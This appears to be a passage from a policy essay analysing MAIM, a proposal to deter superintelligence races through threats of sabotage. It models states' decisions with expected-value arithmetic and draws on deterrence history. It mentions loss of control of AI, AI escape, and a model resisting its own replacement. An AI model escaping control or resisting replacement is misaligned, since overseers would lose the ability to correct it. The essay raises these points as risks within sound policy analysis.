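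MIRI notes that states are often risk-averse, so a high chance of losing a huge investment might deter a government even if racing had a better average outcome than stopping. In the example, racing brings a 10 percent chance of a net gain of 95 and a 90 percent chance of losing 5. A government that weighted losses slightly more than twice as heavily as gains would stop.

Fear of a rival, by contrast, makes racing more attractive. Suppose the government believes that if it stops or fails, another country will build superintelligence and inflict a loss of 50. Success would then be worth 150, the original gain of 100 plus the avoided loss of 50. Racing would be worth 10 more than stopping, up from 5 in the original example.

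#### Threats that only slow a project down

Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM would be useful even if a determined state raced anyway, since the threat would reveal the state's intentions and slow its project, partly by making it spend money on protection.

In the inequality, that spending raises the cost of racing but can also lower the chance that sabotage succeeds. If defenses cost another 6 and did not work, the value of racing would fall from 5 to −1 and the government would stop. If the same defenses cut the chance of successful sabotage from 90 to 80 percent, racing would be worth 9, so the threat would have given the government a stronger reason to continue.

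Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would pursue dominance "at all costs" if it expected the firm response they describe. But a state can choose to race without being that determined. The government in the original example races for an average gain of only 5.

### What winning would be worth

The arguments so far depend on the assumption that superintelligence would greatly benefit whoever built it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that governments overestimate this benefit, partly because the builder might lose control of its AI. They begin with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. A country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both do, and 0 if only its rival does.

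To account for the risk of catastrophe, the paper lowers each country's payoff from a mutual race from 2 to 1. Racing is still each country's best strategy, because it yields 1 rather than 0 if the rival races and 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back. But if being the only one to race were worth less than 3, a country that expected its rival to hold back would do better to hold back too.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give reasons to think the payoff from being the only country to race might be that low. A small lead might not bring a decisive advantage, and a rival could narrow the lead by stealing models. They accept that racing might be justified if the other country were certain to race, but argue that each country's choice influences the other's.

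Loss of control can also be added to the decision inequality. Suppose that keeping control would bring a gain of 100 and that losing it would be equally bad. If the chance of losing control is *q*, the expected gain becomes:

G = 100(1 − q) − 100q = 100 − 200q

With a project cost of 5 and no threat of sabotage, the government should stop if *q* is above 47.5 percent. A 90 percent chance of successful sabotage lowers this to 25 percent. The thresholds are much lower if losing control would be ten times as bad as success would be good:

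| How bad losing control would be | Chance of losing control above which the government stops, without a threat | The same, with a 90% chance of successful sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| As bad as success would be good | 47.5% | 25% |
| Ten times as bad | 8.6% | 4.5% |

A threat too weak to deter a confident government might therefore deter a worried one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that human extinction could be much worse than domination by a rival, so the second row is more relevant than the first to a leader who takes extinction seriously. They add that reliable control over AI would still leave a builder exposed to misuse, a preventive war or a gradual loss of power to its machines. But leaders who trusted their engineers might set *q* close to zero and race ahead.

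Another game from RAND supports the idea that perceived risk matters. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries choose between a baseline strategy and a faster one with less attention to risk. Both tend to choose the faster strategy if the benefits of finishing first exceed the perceived risks of speed. If the perceived risks are greater, the countries may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. Both countries in the game have the same information and the same view of the risks, which is unlikely in a real rivalry.

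The advantage from more capable AI might also be smaller because nuclear weapons would still protect the countries that have them. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents several views of how AGI would affect international security. In one, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a state safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, because nobody could test such an attack under real conditions and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep vital systems off computer networks. Fearon also doubts that AGI could produce a perfect defense against nuclear attack. A country with nuclear weapons could therefore still resist demands on matters it cared about enough.

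If Fearon is right, a government has less to gain from racing, but its rivals also have less reason to risk a war to stop it. If he is wrong, the rivals' threat is easier to believe, but the government also has more reason to keep racing. Fear of losing control of superintelligence avoids this trade-off because it makes the project less attractive to the government and more alarming to everyone else. MAIM would therefore work best if both sides worried more about controlling superintelligence than about who would own it.

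### How far the comparison with MAD holds

Hendrycks and colleagues recall that states once sought a nuclear monopoly, then came to accept that a bid for dominance risked a preemptive strike. They expect AI to follow a similar course because "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with MAD on seven conditions that they think made MAD work. They judge that MAIM clearly lacks four (a clear red line, visible violations, a known attacker and shared understanding) and that the other three are uncertain.

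| What supports MAD | Wildeford and Delaney's doubt about MAIM | Hendrycks and Khoja's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | AI has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch | Vague lines can deter, and talks can clarify them |
| Attacks that are visible in time | Developers may hide a project, or outsiders may misjudge it | Inspections would make projects easier to see |
| A known attacker | AI may make attacks impossible to trace | The risk of sabotage deters even if nobody can trace it |
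| Weapons that survive a first strike | A country might be unable to respond after an AI-enabled attack | MAIM depends on acting first, not on retaliating |
| Retaliation that almost certainly works | Sabotage may fail | Today's AI projects are vulnerable |
| Weapons that stay under control | Advanced AI may escape | The danger of escape gives even allies a reason for concern |
| Shared understanding | Governments do not yet think in these terms | Norms will change as officials grasp the stakes |

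Hendrycks and Khoja consider many of these comparisons unhelpful. They argue that MAD succeeded even though its assumptions about rational leaders and secure weapons did not fully hold, and that the case for MAIM rests on features of AI rather than on the nuclear parallel. They are right that a government deciding whether to race needs to know only how likely sabotage is, not who would carry it out.

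Knowing who the attacker is matters more once sabotage has begun, because a target that doesn't know can't tell whose demands to meet or whose promises to rely on if it stops the project. Sabotage also has less room for failure than nuclear retaliation, which would be devastating even if many missiles failed. An attack that misses part of an AI project may leave enough for the developer to continue.

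Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks MAIM inverts the logic of MAD because it makes threatening to attack first a permanent policy. He adds that a country able to finish its superintelligence before the attack could then prevent it. The threat would give such a country a reason to hurry.

This last criticism depends on how quickly a finished system would become useful. Mazarr himself expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and to advance unevenly across fields. If he is right, a developer would not suddenly become immune to attack, but its rivals would have more trouble deciding when to act.

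### Whether the attacker would carry out the threat

The chance *p* in the inequality is the chance that the rival attacks multiplied by the chance that its attack works. If the target's leaders think the rival is 60 percent likely to attack and that an attack would be 90 percent likely to succeed, *p* is only 54 percent. Racing is then worth 41, and the rival would have to threaten a punishment of about 76 to make stopping the better choice. Even the threat of an attack that was certain to work would deter this government only if its leaders thought the rival more than 95 percent likely to launch it.

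Wildeford and Delaney think a serious weakness of MAIM is that the target could deter the attacker. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States declared that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would therefore risk nuclear war by disabling an American AI project, and its leaders might prefer to risk American domination.

Hendrycks and Khoja point out that MAIM does not rely on retaliation, but the objection is about retaliation by the target. Their argument about survival is a better reply. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to destroy its independence might accept risks that it would refuse in an ordinary dispute. It would have to be very confident in that forecast, and Wildeford and Delaney doubt that leaders would be.

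#### Mild and severe threats

The threats that are easiest to believe are not the most likely to stop a project. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller observes that if an attack costs almost nothing, a state has little reason not to try it, even if it will probably fail. A developer can more readily believe that a hostile government will hack its systems than that it will fire missiles at its data centers.

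Suppose a rival is 95 percent likely to attempt a cyberattack that has a 20 percent chance of stopping the project, and 20 percent likely to launch a missile strike that has a 90 percent chance of stopping it. These invented numbers make the two threats about equally likely to stop the project, at 19 and 18 percent. If they were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 34 percent, far too low to deter the government in the example.

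According to IAPS, China has issued many "final warnings" that did not amount to much, so the United States might mistake a real threat for a bluff. An escalation ladder is meant to help with this problem, since a cyberattack followed by more serious sabotage would be harder to dismiss. But if China stopped after the cyberattack, American leaders might conclude that it was afraid to go further.

#### How the target can weaken the threat

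The target can also reduce the chance of a successful attack. Mueller divides its options into protecting its projects, threatening retaliation, and reassuring the potential attacker. Protection is expensive, and most of the cost comes up front. If the United States is the target, threatening retaliation may cost it less because it already has armed forces prepared to fight China. Mueller thinks the threat would probably have to go beyond damaging China's AI industry.

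An attacker that expects to remain anonymous has less reason to fear retaliation, which makes its threat more believable. However, a state that has publicly threatened to sabotage AI projects would be an obvious suspect when one of them failed.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) favors making the AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack, and presents this as a way to deter conflict without interrupting American progress. If resilience cut the chance of successful sabotage from 90 to 50 percent, the value of racing in the example would rise from 5 to 45. An attack would look less worthwhile, which might preserve the peace, but the threat of attack would lose most of its power to enforce a ceiling.

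#### Norms and domestic politics

Wildeford and Delaney also point out that governments regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data center as outrageous. MAIM would require officials to see some training runs or data centers as acts of war. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Rehman and colleagues object that threatening to sabotage a rival's work is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defense for aggression, and that the state seeking total dominance is the one acting coercively.

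Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to change as the danger becomes clearer, and remark that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. The comparison shows that strategic ideas can change within a few decades, but opinion on MAIM might not change soon enough. Governments accepted MAD only after they had seen nuclear weapons used and had built large arsenals, whereas they would have to accept MAIM before anyone has built superintelligence.

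Domestic politics could also make the target less willing to give way. An American president who slowed AI development after a Chinese threat might look weak. Wildeford and Delaney warn that opponents could call the slowdown giving in to blackmail, but add that public opposition to war could push the government toward a settlement. IAPS suggests that the government could present a slowdown as a response to its own safety concerns, which would make concessions easier to defend.

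MIRI suggests that a government might let private companies continue because it feared that interfering would spoil the country's chance of winning the AI race. The companies would then keep racing unless officials acted against some of the country's most valuable businesses. But investors might withdraw before the government decided, since the threat puts their money at risk and they would receive only part of any national gain.

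### Delaney's estimate

Oscar Delaney, in his review of the debate for IAPS, tries to put a number on MAIM's chance of restraining the United States. He divides the prediction into three claims:

| Claim | Delaney's credence | His main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% | China will probably become more aware of AI's importance, but may find the idea of total dominance too speculative |
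| If so, China will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months | 60% | China would have a strong motive, but its leaders and institutions might hesitate |
| If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | 60% | China could do considerable damage without nuclear weapons, and Americans would badly want to avoid a major war |

Multiplying the three credences gives 25.2 percent, which Delaney rounds to about 25. Raising each by 10 percentage points would give 39 percent, and lowering each by 10 would give 15.

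Delaney describes the claims as "largely independent", but multiplying his figures doesn't require independence if each later figure assumes that the earlier claims are true. He calls his figures conditional, so the method is sound. It is less clear whether he actually adjusted each judgment for the claims before it. If the same figures were instead separate estimates for each claim, the chance that all three were true could be anywhere from 0 to 60 percent, depending on how the claims were related.

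Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate, so his credence in the second claim partly depends on what China believes about the third. A shared belief in the power of superintelligence could also make the second claim more likely but the third less likely, because China would be more willing to attack and the United States less willing to stop. But Delaney thinks that a China worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI, which would make an American concession more likely.

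It is also unclear what the 25 percent measures. Delaney describes it as the chance that these pressures slow AI development by at least six months. But he counts the claim about Chinese attacks as true only if the attacks cause a delay that long. On his figures, the chance of such a delay is 42 percent (0.7 × 0.6), whether or not the United States then backs down. The 25 percent is better understood as the chance of a damaging attack followed by an American concession.

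Even the 42 percent leaves out the result that MAIM's proponents want most, in which American leaders never begin to race because they expect a successful attack, and so no attack takes place. Delaney recognizes that they might make this choice, but his definition of the second claim doesn't count it. His estimate helps separate the arguments about Chinese fear, Chinese action and American resolve, but it is a poor measure of how often deterrence would succeed.

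### Unequal powers

According to Barnett and Scher, a standoff is stable only if each side can see and disrupt the other's work well enough. The United States and China differ in how well they meet this condition.

#### The United States and China

As discussed earlier, the United States could attack China's AI projects more easily than China could attack America's. Suppose American sabotage would be 90 percent likely to stop a Chinese project, while Chinese sabotage would be 40 percent likely to stop an American one. With the same gain and cost as before:

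| Country considering a race | Chance that sabotage stops it | Value of racing | Punishment needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 90% | 5 | More than 5.6 |
| United States | 40% | 55 | More than 137.5 |

China would have to threaten a loss greater than the value of the prize. Mazarr argues that MAIM's basic threat isn't credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He may overstate the number of targets, since the model of military strikes described earlier requires only a few dozen, but that model supports his conclusion in China's case.

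Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions includes nuclear attacks, although he thinks China is much less likely to use the most severe measures than the mildest. A nuclear threat could supply the punishment missing from the table, but American leaders would have to believe that China would risk its own destruction over an AI project.

China might also have a better option than attacking. Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that Chinese leaders may be content to follow closely behind American developers, copy their advances and use the technology more effectively. They may also doubt that Washington could control and use an AGI built by a private laboratory. An attack would interrupt the research that China hoped to copy. This strategy would become less attractive if a recursion widened the American lead.

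#### Whether Beijing takes superintelligence seriously

The credibility of a threat from Beijing depends on how much its leaders fear American superintelligence. According to Mazarr, most reports on Chinese official thinking agree that Chinese experts don't see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They expect a gradual competition in which using AI throughout the economy matters as much as having the best model. They also see a long-term advantage in open models, which other countries can adopt and adapt.

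In its article on the CNAS report, Guancha objected that AGI does not yet exist, which supports the same conclusion. But a news site's reaction is weak evidence of what officials believe, and Guancha had an obvious reason to make the American argument look foolish.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that outsiders should assume Chinese analysts are as alert to AI's strategic importance as American ones. This is a prudent assumption for an American planner, but it is not evidence about Chinese beliefs, since two groups of analysts can draw different conclusions from the same research. Chinese officials could also change their minds quickly. Mazarr wrote before Anthropic and METR published figures on faster AI research in autumn 2026, and those figures gave Beijing more reason to worry about a widening lead.

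If Chinese leaders thought superintelligence was far away, they would have less reason to race to build it, so the United States could deter them more easily. But they would also be less likely to attack an American project, so American developers would have less reason to hold back, and a ceiling that depended on Chinese threats would be at its weakest.

#### Russia and middle powers

Russia might have a stronger reason to attack than China does because, as Delaney observes, it can't otherwise compete in AI, so it has little hope of protecting itself by catching up. It also has no comparable AI project for the United States to disable in return. The threat between Russia and an AI superpower would therefore not be mutual, despite MAIM's name, and ordinary military retaliation would be the main restraint on Russia.

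Threats from more countries could make a race less attractive. If three countries each had an independent 50 percent chance of stopping an American project, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 87.5 percent, still short of the 95 percent needed in the original example. If the United States tried to bargain, it might have to satisfy three governments that wanted different limits.

Most middle powers could not credibly threaten data centers inside the United States or China. Some could refuse to supply chipmaking equipment or to host data centers, which would carry less risk of war. Middle powers would be far more exposed as targets. If a coalition had a 98 percent chance of stopping a middle power's project, the expected value of racing would be −3, even with a gain of 100 and no added punishment. A treaty backed by the United States and China could therefore deter smaller countries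 much more easily than either superpower could deter the other.

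## What the target is promised if it stops

A government has no reason to stop its AI project if it expects to be sabotaged anyway, or expects its rival to build superintelligence in the meantime. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who helped found modern deterrence theory, argued that an effective threat includes a promise. "Stop or I'll shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will prevent the shot. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) quotes Schelling's rule that the pain threatened against a target must "appear contingent on his behavior".

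### The assurance dilemma

Reid Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, thinks governments work hard to make their threats credible but neglect what they promise a target that complies. By his count, American national security strategies since 1987 contain on average thirteen times as many threats as assurances. Estimates of how often American threats have succeeded range from 18 to 31 percent, but they don't show how many threats failed because they lacked a promise.

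Steps that make a threat more believable often make the promise less so. Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, calls this the assurance dilemma. A state that puts missiles within range of a rival's data centers shows that it can attack them, but it could also attack them after the rival has complied. The rival may even suspect that the demand is a pretext for an attack already in preparation. Pauly describes three more fears, which can arise even if the threatening state is sincere, and a remedy for each:

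| What the target fears | Pauly's remedy | How it might apply to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Giving way on one issue won't end the pressure, because the threatening state has other demands | Tie each penalty to a single demand | Threaten sabotage only over an intelligence recursion, and keep Taiwan and trade separate |
| Another government or a domestic faction will attack anyway | Restrain anyone who could spoil the bargain | Keep allies' hackers from attacking a project that has stopped |
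| Admitting past work will reveal new offenses and invite harsher demands | Tell the target privately what one already knows | Show a rival the evidence of its secret data center before asking it to declare one |

A threat can fail if the target has even a small doubt that stopping will spare it. In the last section's example, a threatened punishment of 6 made racing worth −0.4 and stopping worth 0, so the government preferred to stop. If it saw a 10 percent chance of being punished even after stopping, stopping would be worth −0.6 and it would race. With a punishment of 60, it would stop unless it put that chance above about 82 percent.

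Pauly likewise finds that targets accept a greater risk of a broken promise when the threatened harm is more severe. In 2003, after the American invasion of Iraq, Iran scaled back its nuclear weapons work even though the United States had made no effort to reassure it. Pauly acknowledges that this is largely inconsistent with his theory but points out that Iran hid part of the program instead of ending it.

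### Libya's disarmament and its aftermath

Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, pursued nuclear weapons for decades despite American pressure. In April 1986, after Libyan-backed terrorists had bombed a Berlin nightclub, American aircraft attacked Libya and hit one of his homes. He kept the nuclear program going and moved it further underground. Pauly argues that Qaddafi correctly understood that no concession would satisfy the Reagan administration, because it wanted him out of power. American threats became more believable after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but Libya then paid at least $100 million for a uranium enrichment plant from A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who ran a black market in nuclear technology.

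The United States and Britain had more success with Libya when they worked on the promise. They first separated their demands, linking United Nations sanctions to the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie and American sanctions to Libya's weapons programs. Libya handed over two Lockerbie suspects in 1999, and the UN suspended its sanctions. In 2003 the two governments negotiated secretly over the weapons and kept Israel and hawkish American officials out of the talks. That October they intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. They confronted Libya with the evidence privately instead of announcing the seizure, and within two weeks Libya let in a team of experts. Qaddafi's son later said that this discretion had reassured his father.

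When American troops captured Saddam Hussein in December 2003, Qaddafi hesitated, even though the capture made the threat to him more vivid. He agreed to proceed only after Tony Blair, the British prime minister, called to promise a positive response. Libya announced on December 19 that it would give up its nuclear weapons program.

Some American officials credited the invasion of Iraq with Libya's decision to give up its weapons programs. Pauly accepts that the invasion made Qaddafi more willing to risk a deal, but notes that the talks opened before it began. Libya also badly wanted relief from sanctions. Much of the evidence about Libyan thinking comes from American and British negotiators and from Qaddafi's son, because nobody knows what became of the Libyan government's archives. The case suggests that the promise was necessary, but it can't show that the promise would have worked without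 the threat.

After the 2003 bargain with Qaddafi, the United States lifted most of its sanctions on Libya, and in 2006 Britain signed a letter in which it and Libya promised not to use force against each other. In 2011, as Qaddafi moved to crush an uprising, the United States, Britain and other NATO members bombed his forces and helped the rebels overthrow him. The rebels killed him that October. According to Pauly, President Barack Obama's advisers concentrated on preventing a massacre and hardly discussed the 2003 bargain. Obama recalled that a few younger staff members worried that intervening would encourage countries like Iran to seek nuclear weapons. On this account, the Americans made the bargain in good faith, but a new administration gave the old promise little weight when it faced a different crisis.

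In 2018, North Korean state media said that the United States had "coaxed" Libya to disarm and then "swallowed it up by force", according to *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the last chapter of Pauly's book. But Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear program in 2015, only four years after Qaddafi's death, so a broken promise to one government does not keep every other government from accepting a later one.

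### What a threatening state would have to promise

For AI, this promise requires the threatening state to show that it isn't racing too, that it will leave permitted work alone, and that it won't use the target's pause to get ahead.

#### Not racing

A government that demanded a halt while expanding its own projects would seem to be trying to win the race by force. IAPS expects that if China sabotaged American AI while building up its own, the United States would probably escalate. A mutual slowdown would be easier to accept if each side trusted the other to keep to it.

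The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defense think tank, claims that Beijing favors AI arms control because it "intends to cheat". The institute expects that American law would hold American companies to the limits, while the Communist Party would make sure China ignored them. It compares this with Germany's behavior under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's under nuclear arms control. Nobody can test the claim until an AI agreement exists, but an official who believed it would treat any Chinese offer to pause as a trap. Chinese officials could cite Libya, or the American withdrawal from the Iran agreement in 2018, as reasons to distrust American promises.

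#### Leaving permitted work alone

A developer that gave up a forbidden project would still have data centers it could use to resume the work, so it would need to believe that its rival could tell permitted work from forbidden work and would not attack on suspicion. If a permitted training run failed by accident a month after the deal, the developer might blame sabotage and conclude that its rival had broken its word.

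Changing demands would also strain the promise. MAIM's proponents want states to keep revising their red lines as technology changes, and a compute ceiling has to fall as algorithms improve. Both are sensible responses to technical progress, but a government that has just complied may see each revision as proof that the demands will never end. The United States gave Japan this impression in 1941, according to *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*. It had cut off oil exports that supplied about 80 percent of Japan's needs. When Japan offered concessions in August, President Franklin Roosevelt added two conditions, and in November he added ten more demands. Japan's leaders concluded that nothing they offered would end the embargo, and they went to war. A treaty could reduce this danger by fixing in advance how the ceiling will fall, so that each reduction is already part of the agreement.

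#### Not exploiting the pause

A state could also follow every rule of a pause and still come out further ahead. Suppose the United States has 100 units of chips and China has 20, and both stop large training runs for two years but keep buying hardware. If the American stock doubles each year and the Chinese stock grows by half, they end with 400 and 45. The United States would then have almost nine times as many chips as China, up from five times, and China would have good reason to regret the deal.

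Pauly distinguishes the fear of immediate punishment from the fear that a concession will weaken the state that makes it and so invite new demands later. Czechoslovakia lost its border fortifications when it surrendered the Sudetenland to Germany in 1938. A country that closed its leading AI projects could likewise lose the staff and experience it would need if the agreement collapsed.

### Promising not to abuse a decisive advantage

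A state leading in AI might try to avoid a pause by promising to use superintelligence only peacefully. Delaney, in his review for IAPS, finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it once it had superintelligence. States usually keep promises partly because breaking them has consequences, such as retaliation, sanctions or the loss of allies. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore all of these.

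Delaney suggests that the United States could write the promise into its AI systems. Developers already publish specifications of how their models should behave, and these could forbid a model from helping to overthrow foreign governments and require it to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit. China would also have to verify that the rule was in the model the government actually used, and that training had made the model obey it. A model that resisted its own replacement would be harder for its makers to correct if something else went wrong, which could add to the risk of losing control of AI.

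Restraint might instead be in the leader's interest. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage from an overwhelming one, which would let a state win with almost no losses. With only a decisive advantage, the United States might prefer trade and rapid economic growth to a damaging confrontation, especially if a few Chinese nuclear weapons could still reach American cities. This gives China some reason to hope for restraint, but it would have less reason as the American lead grew.

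Delaney also recommends confidence-building measures to persuade China that the United States does not plan to crush it, since a less frightened China would be less likely to attack. He offers this advice to people who would rather see America race than accept MAIM. All these remedies might reduce tension, but a cautious government would not rely on them for its survival. Both countries would be safer if neither gained such an advantage, and a ceiling is meant to ensure that neither does.

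### Turning threats into an agreement

#### Reciprocal inspection

Inspections can reassure as well as detect breaches, if both sides allow them. A state that opens its data centers to inspectors gives its rival evidence that it isn't racing. IAPS recommends developing verification methods now, whatever one thinks of MAIM, so that governments can use them later.

Nobody has offered to end export controls on China if it stays below an AI ceiling, and current diplomacy is far from such a bargain. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the dialogue that followed the summit between Trump and Xi to remain a modest exchange of technical practices that leaves out export controls and doesn't seek an arms-control agreement. This narrow agenda follows Pauly's advice to separate issues and could build some trust between experts, but a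 ceiling on chips could hardly leave out export controls.

#### Joint off-switches

Barnett and Scher's Off Switch, mentioned earlier, would let states halt AI development together. In a joint version, several governments would share control over whether large clusters could train new models, perhaps through permissions built into the chips. Much would depend on who could use it:

| Who can stop training | Advantage | Weakness |
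|---|---|---|
| Each government can stop the other's projects | It can act at once against a breach | A country that is behind could use the switch to catch up |
| Either government can stop both countries' projects | Whoever uses the switch also halts its own work | A country that is behind has less to lose |
| Both governments must agree to a stop | Neither can abuse the switch | A country that breaks the rules can refuse |

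A switch would make the promise easier to keep than bombing would, because a government can restart an intact data center within hours but can't quickly replace a destroyed one. The target would still have to trust its rival to turn the chips back on. Pauly sees a similar difficulty with economic sanctions, which continue until someone acts to lift them. One solution would be a shutdown that expires after a month unless inspectors have confirmed a breach. A switch wouldn't reach chips that a country had hidden, however, and hackers who gained control of it could halt the AI work of two superpowers.

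#### Earlier limits on chips and data centers

MIRI would base the bargain on the production or concentration of chips, which are both easier to observe than research. An early limit would also reduce what each side had to promise, since neither would yet be close to a decisive advantage. If a country dismantled a forbidden cluster, a threat to attack that cluster would no longer have a target. Pauly's last chapter calls this the ideal kind of threat, one that "loses its teeth" when the other side complies. Threats against power grids or other unrelated assets would remain just as dangerous after compliance.

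The two countries would still have to agree on numbers. A freeze would preserve the American lead, while an equal cap would require the United States to give up far more than China. The Washington Naval Treaty settled a similar dispute by allowing Japan three tons of battleships for every five American tons, and Japan renounced it in 1934. MIRI doubts that either the United States or China would be content with inferiority. It also asks why states trying to stop AI progress have not yet gone beyond export controls to threats or sabotage. One likely reason is that early evidence of danger is weak.

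Rewards might help persuade a target to stop. MIRI recommends studying how to combine threats with inducements and credible promises to share AI's benefits. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed treaty, Aaron Scher compares this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons but could use nuclear power. He cautions that such precedents make an AI treaty conceivable but not routine. Shared benefits would probably attract smaller countries more than the United States or China, which can build useful AI themselves and mainly want restraint from each other.

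A reward also can't replace the promise not to attack. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy pledged not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Research in Russian archives suggests that Khrushchev was ready to accept the pledge alone, though Pauly notes that only a minority of scholars hold this view.

### Whether threats help or hinder agreement

Hendrycks and Khoja call escalation ladders, transparency and verification "the scaffolding for legitimately enforceable agreements." They expect states to prefer a standoff, in which each can see and disrupt the other's projects, to an all-out race. They argue that enough pressure could lead even a reluctant state to accept an arrangement that benefits both sides.

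The earlier model of military strikes came with a much more pessimistic view of what would follow an attack. The attacker could use the time it had gained to race, but it would probably still lose. Or it could try to set up monitoring "at gunpoint", which would give the other country a strong motive to evade it. The strikes would also confirm the fears that had driven the race.

Much of this disagreement concerns timing. Hendrycks and Khoja mainly discuss threats not yet carried out, while the modeler describes the aftermath of an attack. Before it strikes, a state can still promise to hold back. Afterwards, it must persuade the rival it attacked that the next concession will be treated differently from the last. Libya let experts in after private pressure in 2003, whereas Iran shut inspectors out of the bombed sites after the 2025 strikes. These two cases favor making the offer before using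 force, though they can't settle the matter.

Iraq in the 1990s supports part of each view. The inspections that ended its nuclear program after the Gulf War show that monitoring imposed by force can work. But according to *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to Pauly's book, Iraq never disclosed more than it thought its enemies already knew, and its leaders gradually decided that cooperating would never end the sanctions. Saddam told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and he stopped cooperating. The United States and China would enter a monitoring arrangement undefeated and with nuclear weapons, so either could expel the inspectors much more easily than Iraq could.

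## How sabotage could lead to war

A limited attack on an AI project could start a chain of retaliation and mistakes that ends in a war neither the United States nor China chose. Each could destroy the other with nuclear weapons, though neither would deliberately do so over a ruined training run. MAIM's proponents want any conflict over AI to go no further than disabling AI projects, and Hendrycks and colleagues write that the standoff "need not devolve into mutual assured human destruction."

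### How a limited attack could spread

#### Retaliation for an attack on home soil

A government would face strong pressure to retaliate if its citizens saw a frontier data center in their country destroyed. After Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007, Syria could pretend it had lost nothing important because few people knew the reactor existed, but a frontier data center is too well known for that. TechRadar wrote that bombing Chinese data centers "would effectively be a declaration of war". Global Times wrote that the meaning of such a strike between two nuclear powers "needs no elaboration".

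The victim might want to retaliate in kind but have no suitable target within reach. If the United States bombed a data center in China, China's military would have trouble hitting one on the American mainland. It might instead attack an American base in Japan or an American data center in the Gulf, and either attack would draw in a third country.

#### An attack mistaken for a larger one

Defenders who saw a missile coming would have minutes to work out where it was going and what it carried. Some missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and radar can't show which one is on board. Similarly, staff who find a hacker in a power station's network may not know whether the hacker is spying on a nearby data center, preparing to cut its power, or preparing for war.

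AI could make such mistakes more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that just believing AI could find a rival's submarines and missiles might undermine nuclear deterrence. Governments that feared losing their arsenals would move toward hair-trigger alert and take weaker signs of an attack seriously. Military use of AI could also leave leaders less time to decide. A strike on an AI project close to superintelligence would come when both sides were already worried about their arsenals.

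#### Damage to shared services

A data center that trains AI models may also serve banks and armies, so an attack on it could harm them too. Iran's drone attacks on Amazon's Gulf data centers disrupted banks and payment services. Amazon divides each region's data centers into zones so that one can take over if another fails, but the drones knocked out two of the three zones in one region, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Amazon said that a drone damaged its Bahrain site by landing nearby, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026).

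The US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, and possibly other systems, on Amazon's cloud. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the military did not disclose whether the strikes had affected its operations. Such secrecy is normal in wartime, but it means an attacker may not know what it has hit. A state trying to stop a training run could accidentally disable its rival's military logistics, and the rival might assume the damage was deliberate.

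#### Pressure to strike early

A government may also attack because it expects to lose the chance. Suppose it sees a 40 percent chance that a rival's project is dangerous. Leaving a dangerous project alone would cost it 100. An attack costs 20, mostly in the risk of war, and would now work 80 percent of the time. Attacking at once brings an expected loss of:

20 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 100 = 28

If the government waits six months, it will know whether the project is dangerous and can leave it alone if it is harmless. But by then the rival may have hardened the project against attack.

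| Chance that an attack would still work in six months | Expected loss from attacking now | Expected loss from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 28 | 16 |
| 60% | 28 | 24 |
| 40% | 28 | 32 |

The government does better to attack at once if waiting would lower its chance of success below 50 percent. The government's evidence against the rival is equally weak in every row. If the rival finishes its project within the six months, the effect is the same as if it had hardened the project against attack.

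Hardening a data center against attack can provoke an attack. Burying one takes years, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that rivals could sabotage the project during construction. They also warn that rumors of fortification alone could cause alarm.

### Why small attacks may seem safe

In 1965, the political scientist Glenn Snyder described what strategists now call the stability–instability paradox. If neither side dares to start a nuclear war, each may feel safer starting a smaller conflict, because it expects the other to keep its response small too. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed the line dividing Kashmir and occupied heights near Kargil. Hundreds of soldiers died in the fighting, which stayed limited partly because India kept its aircraft on its own side of the line.

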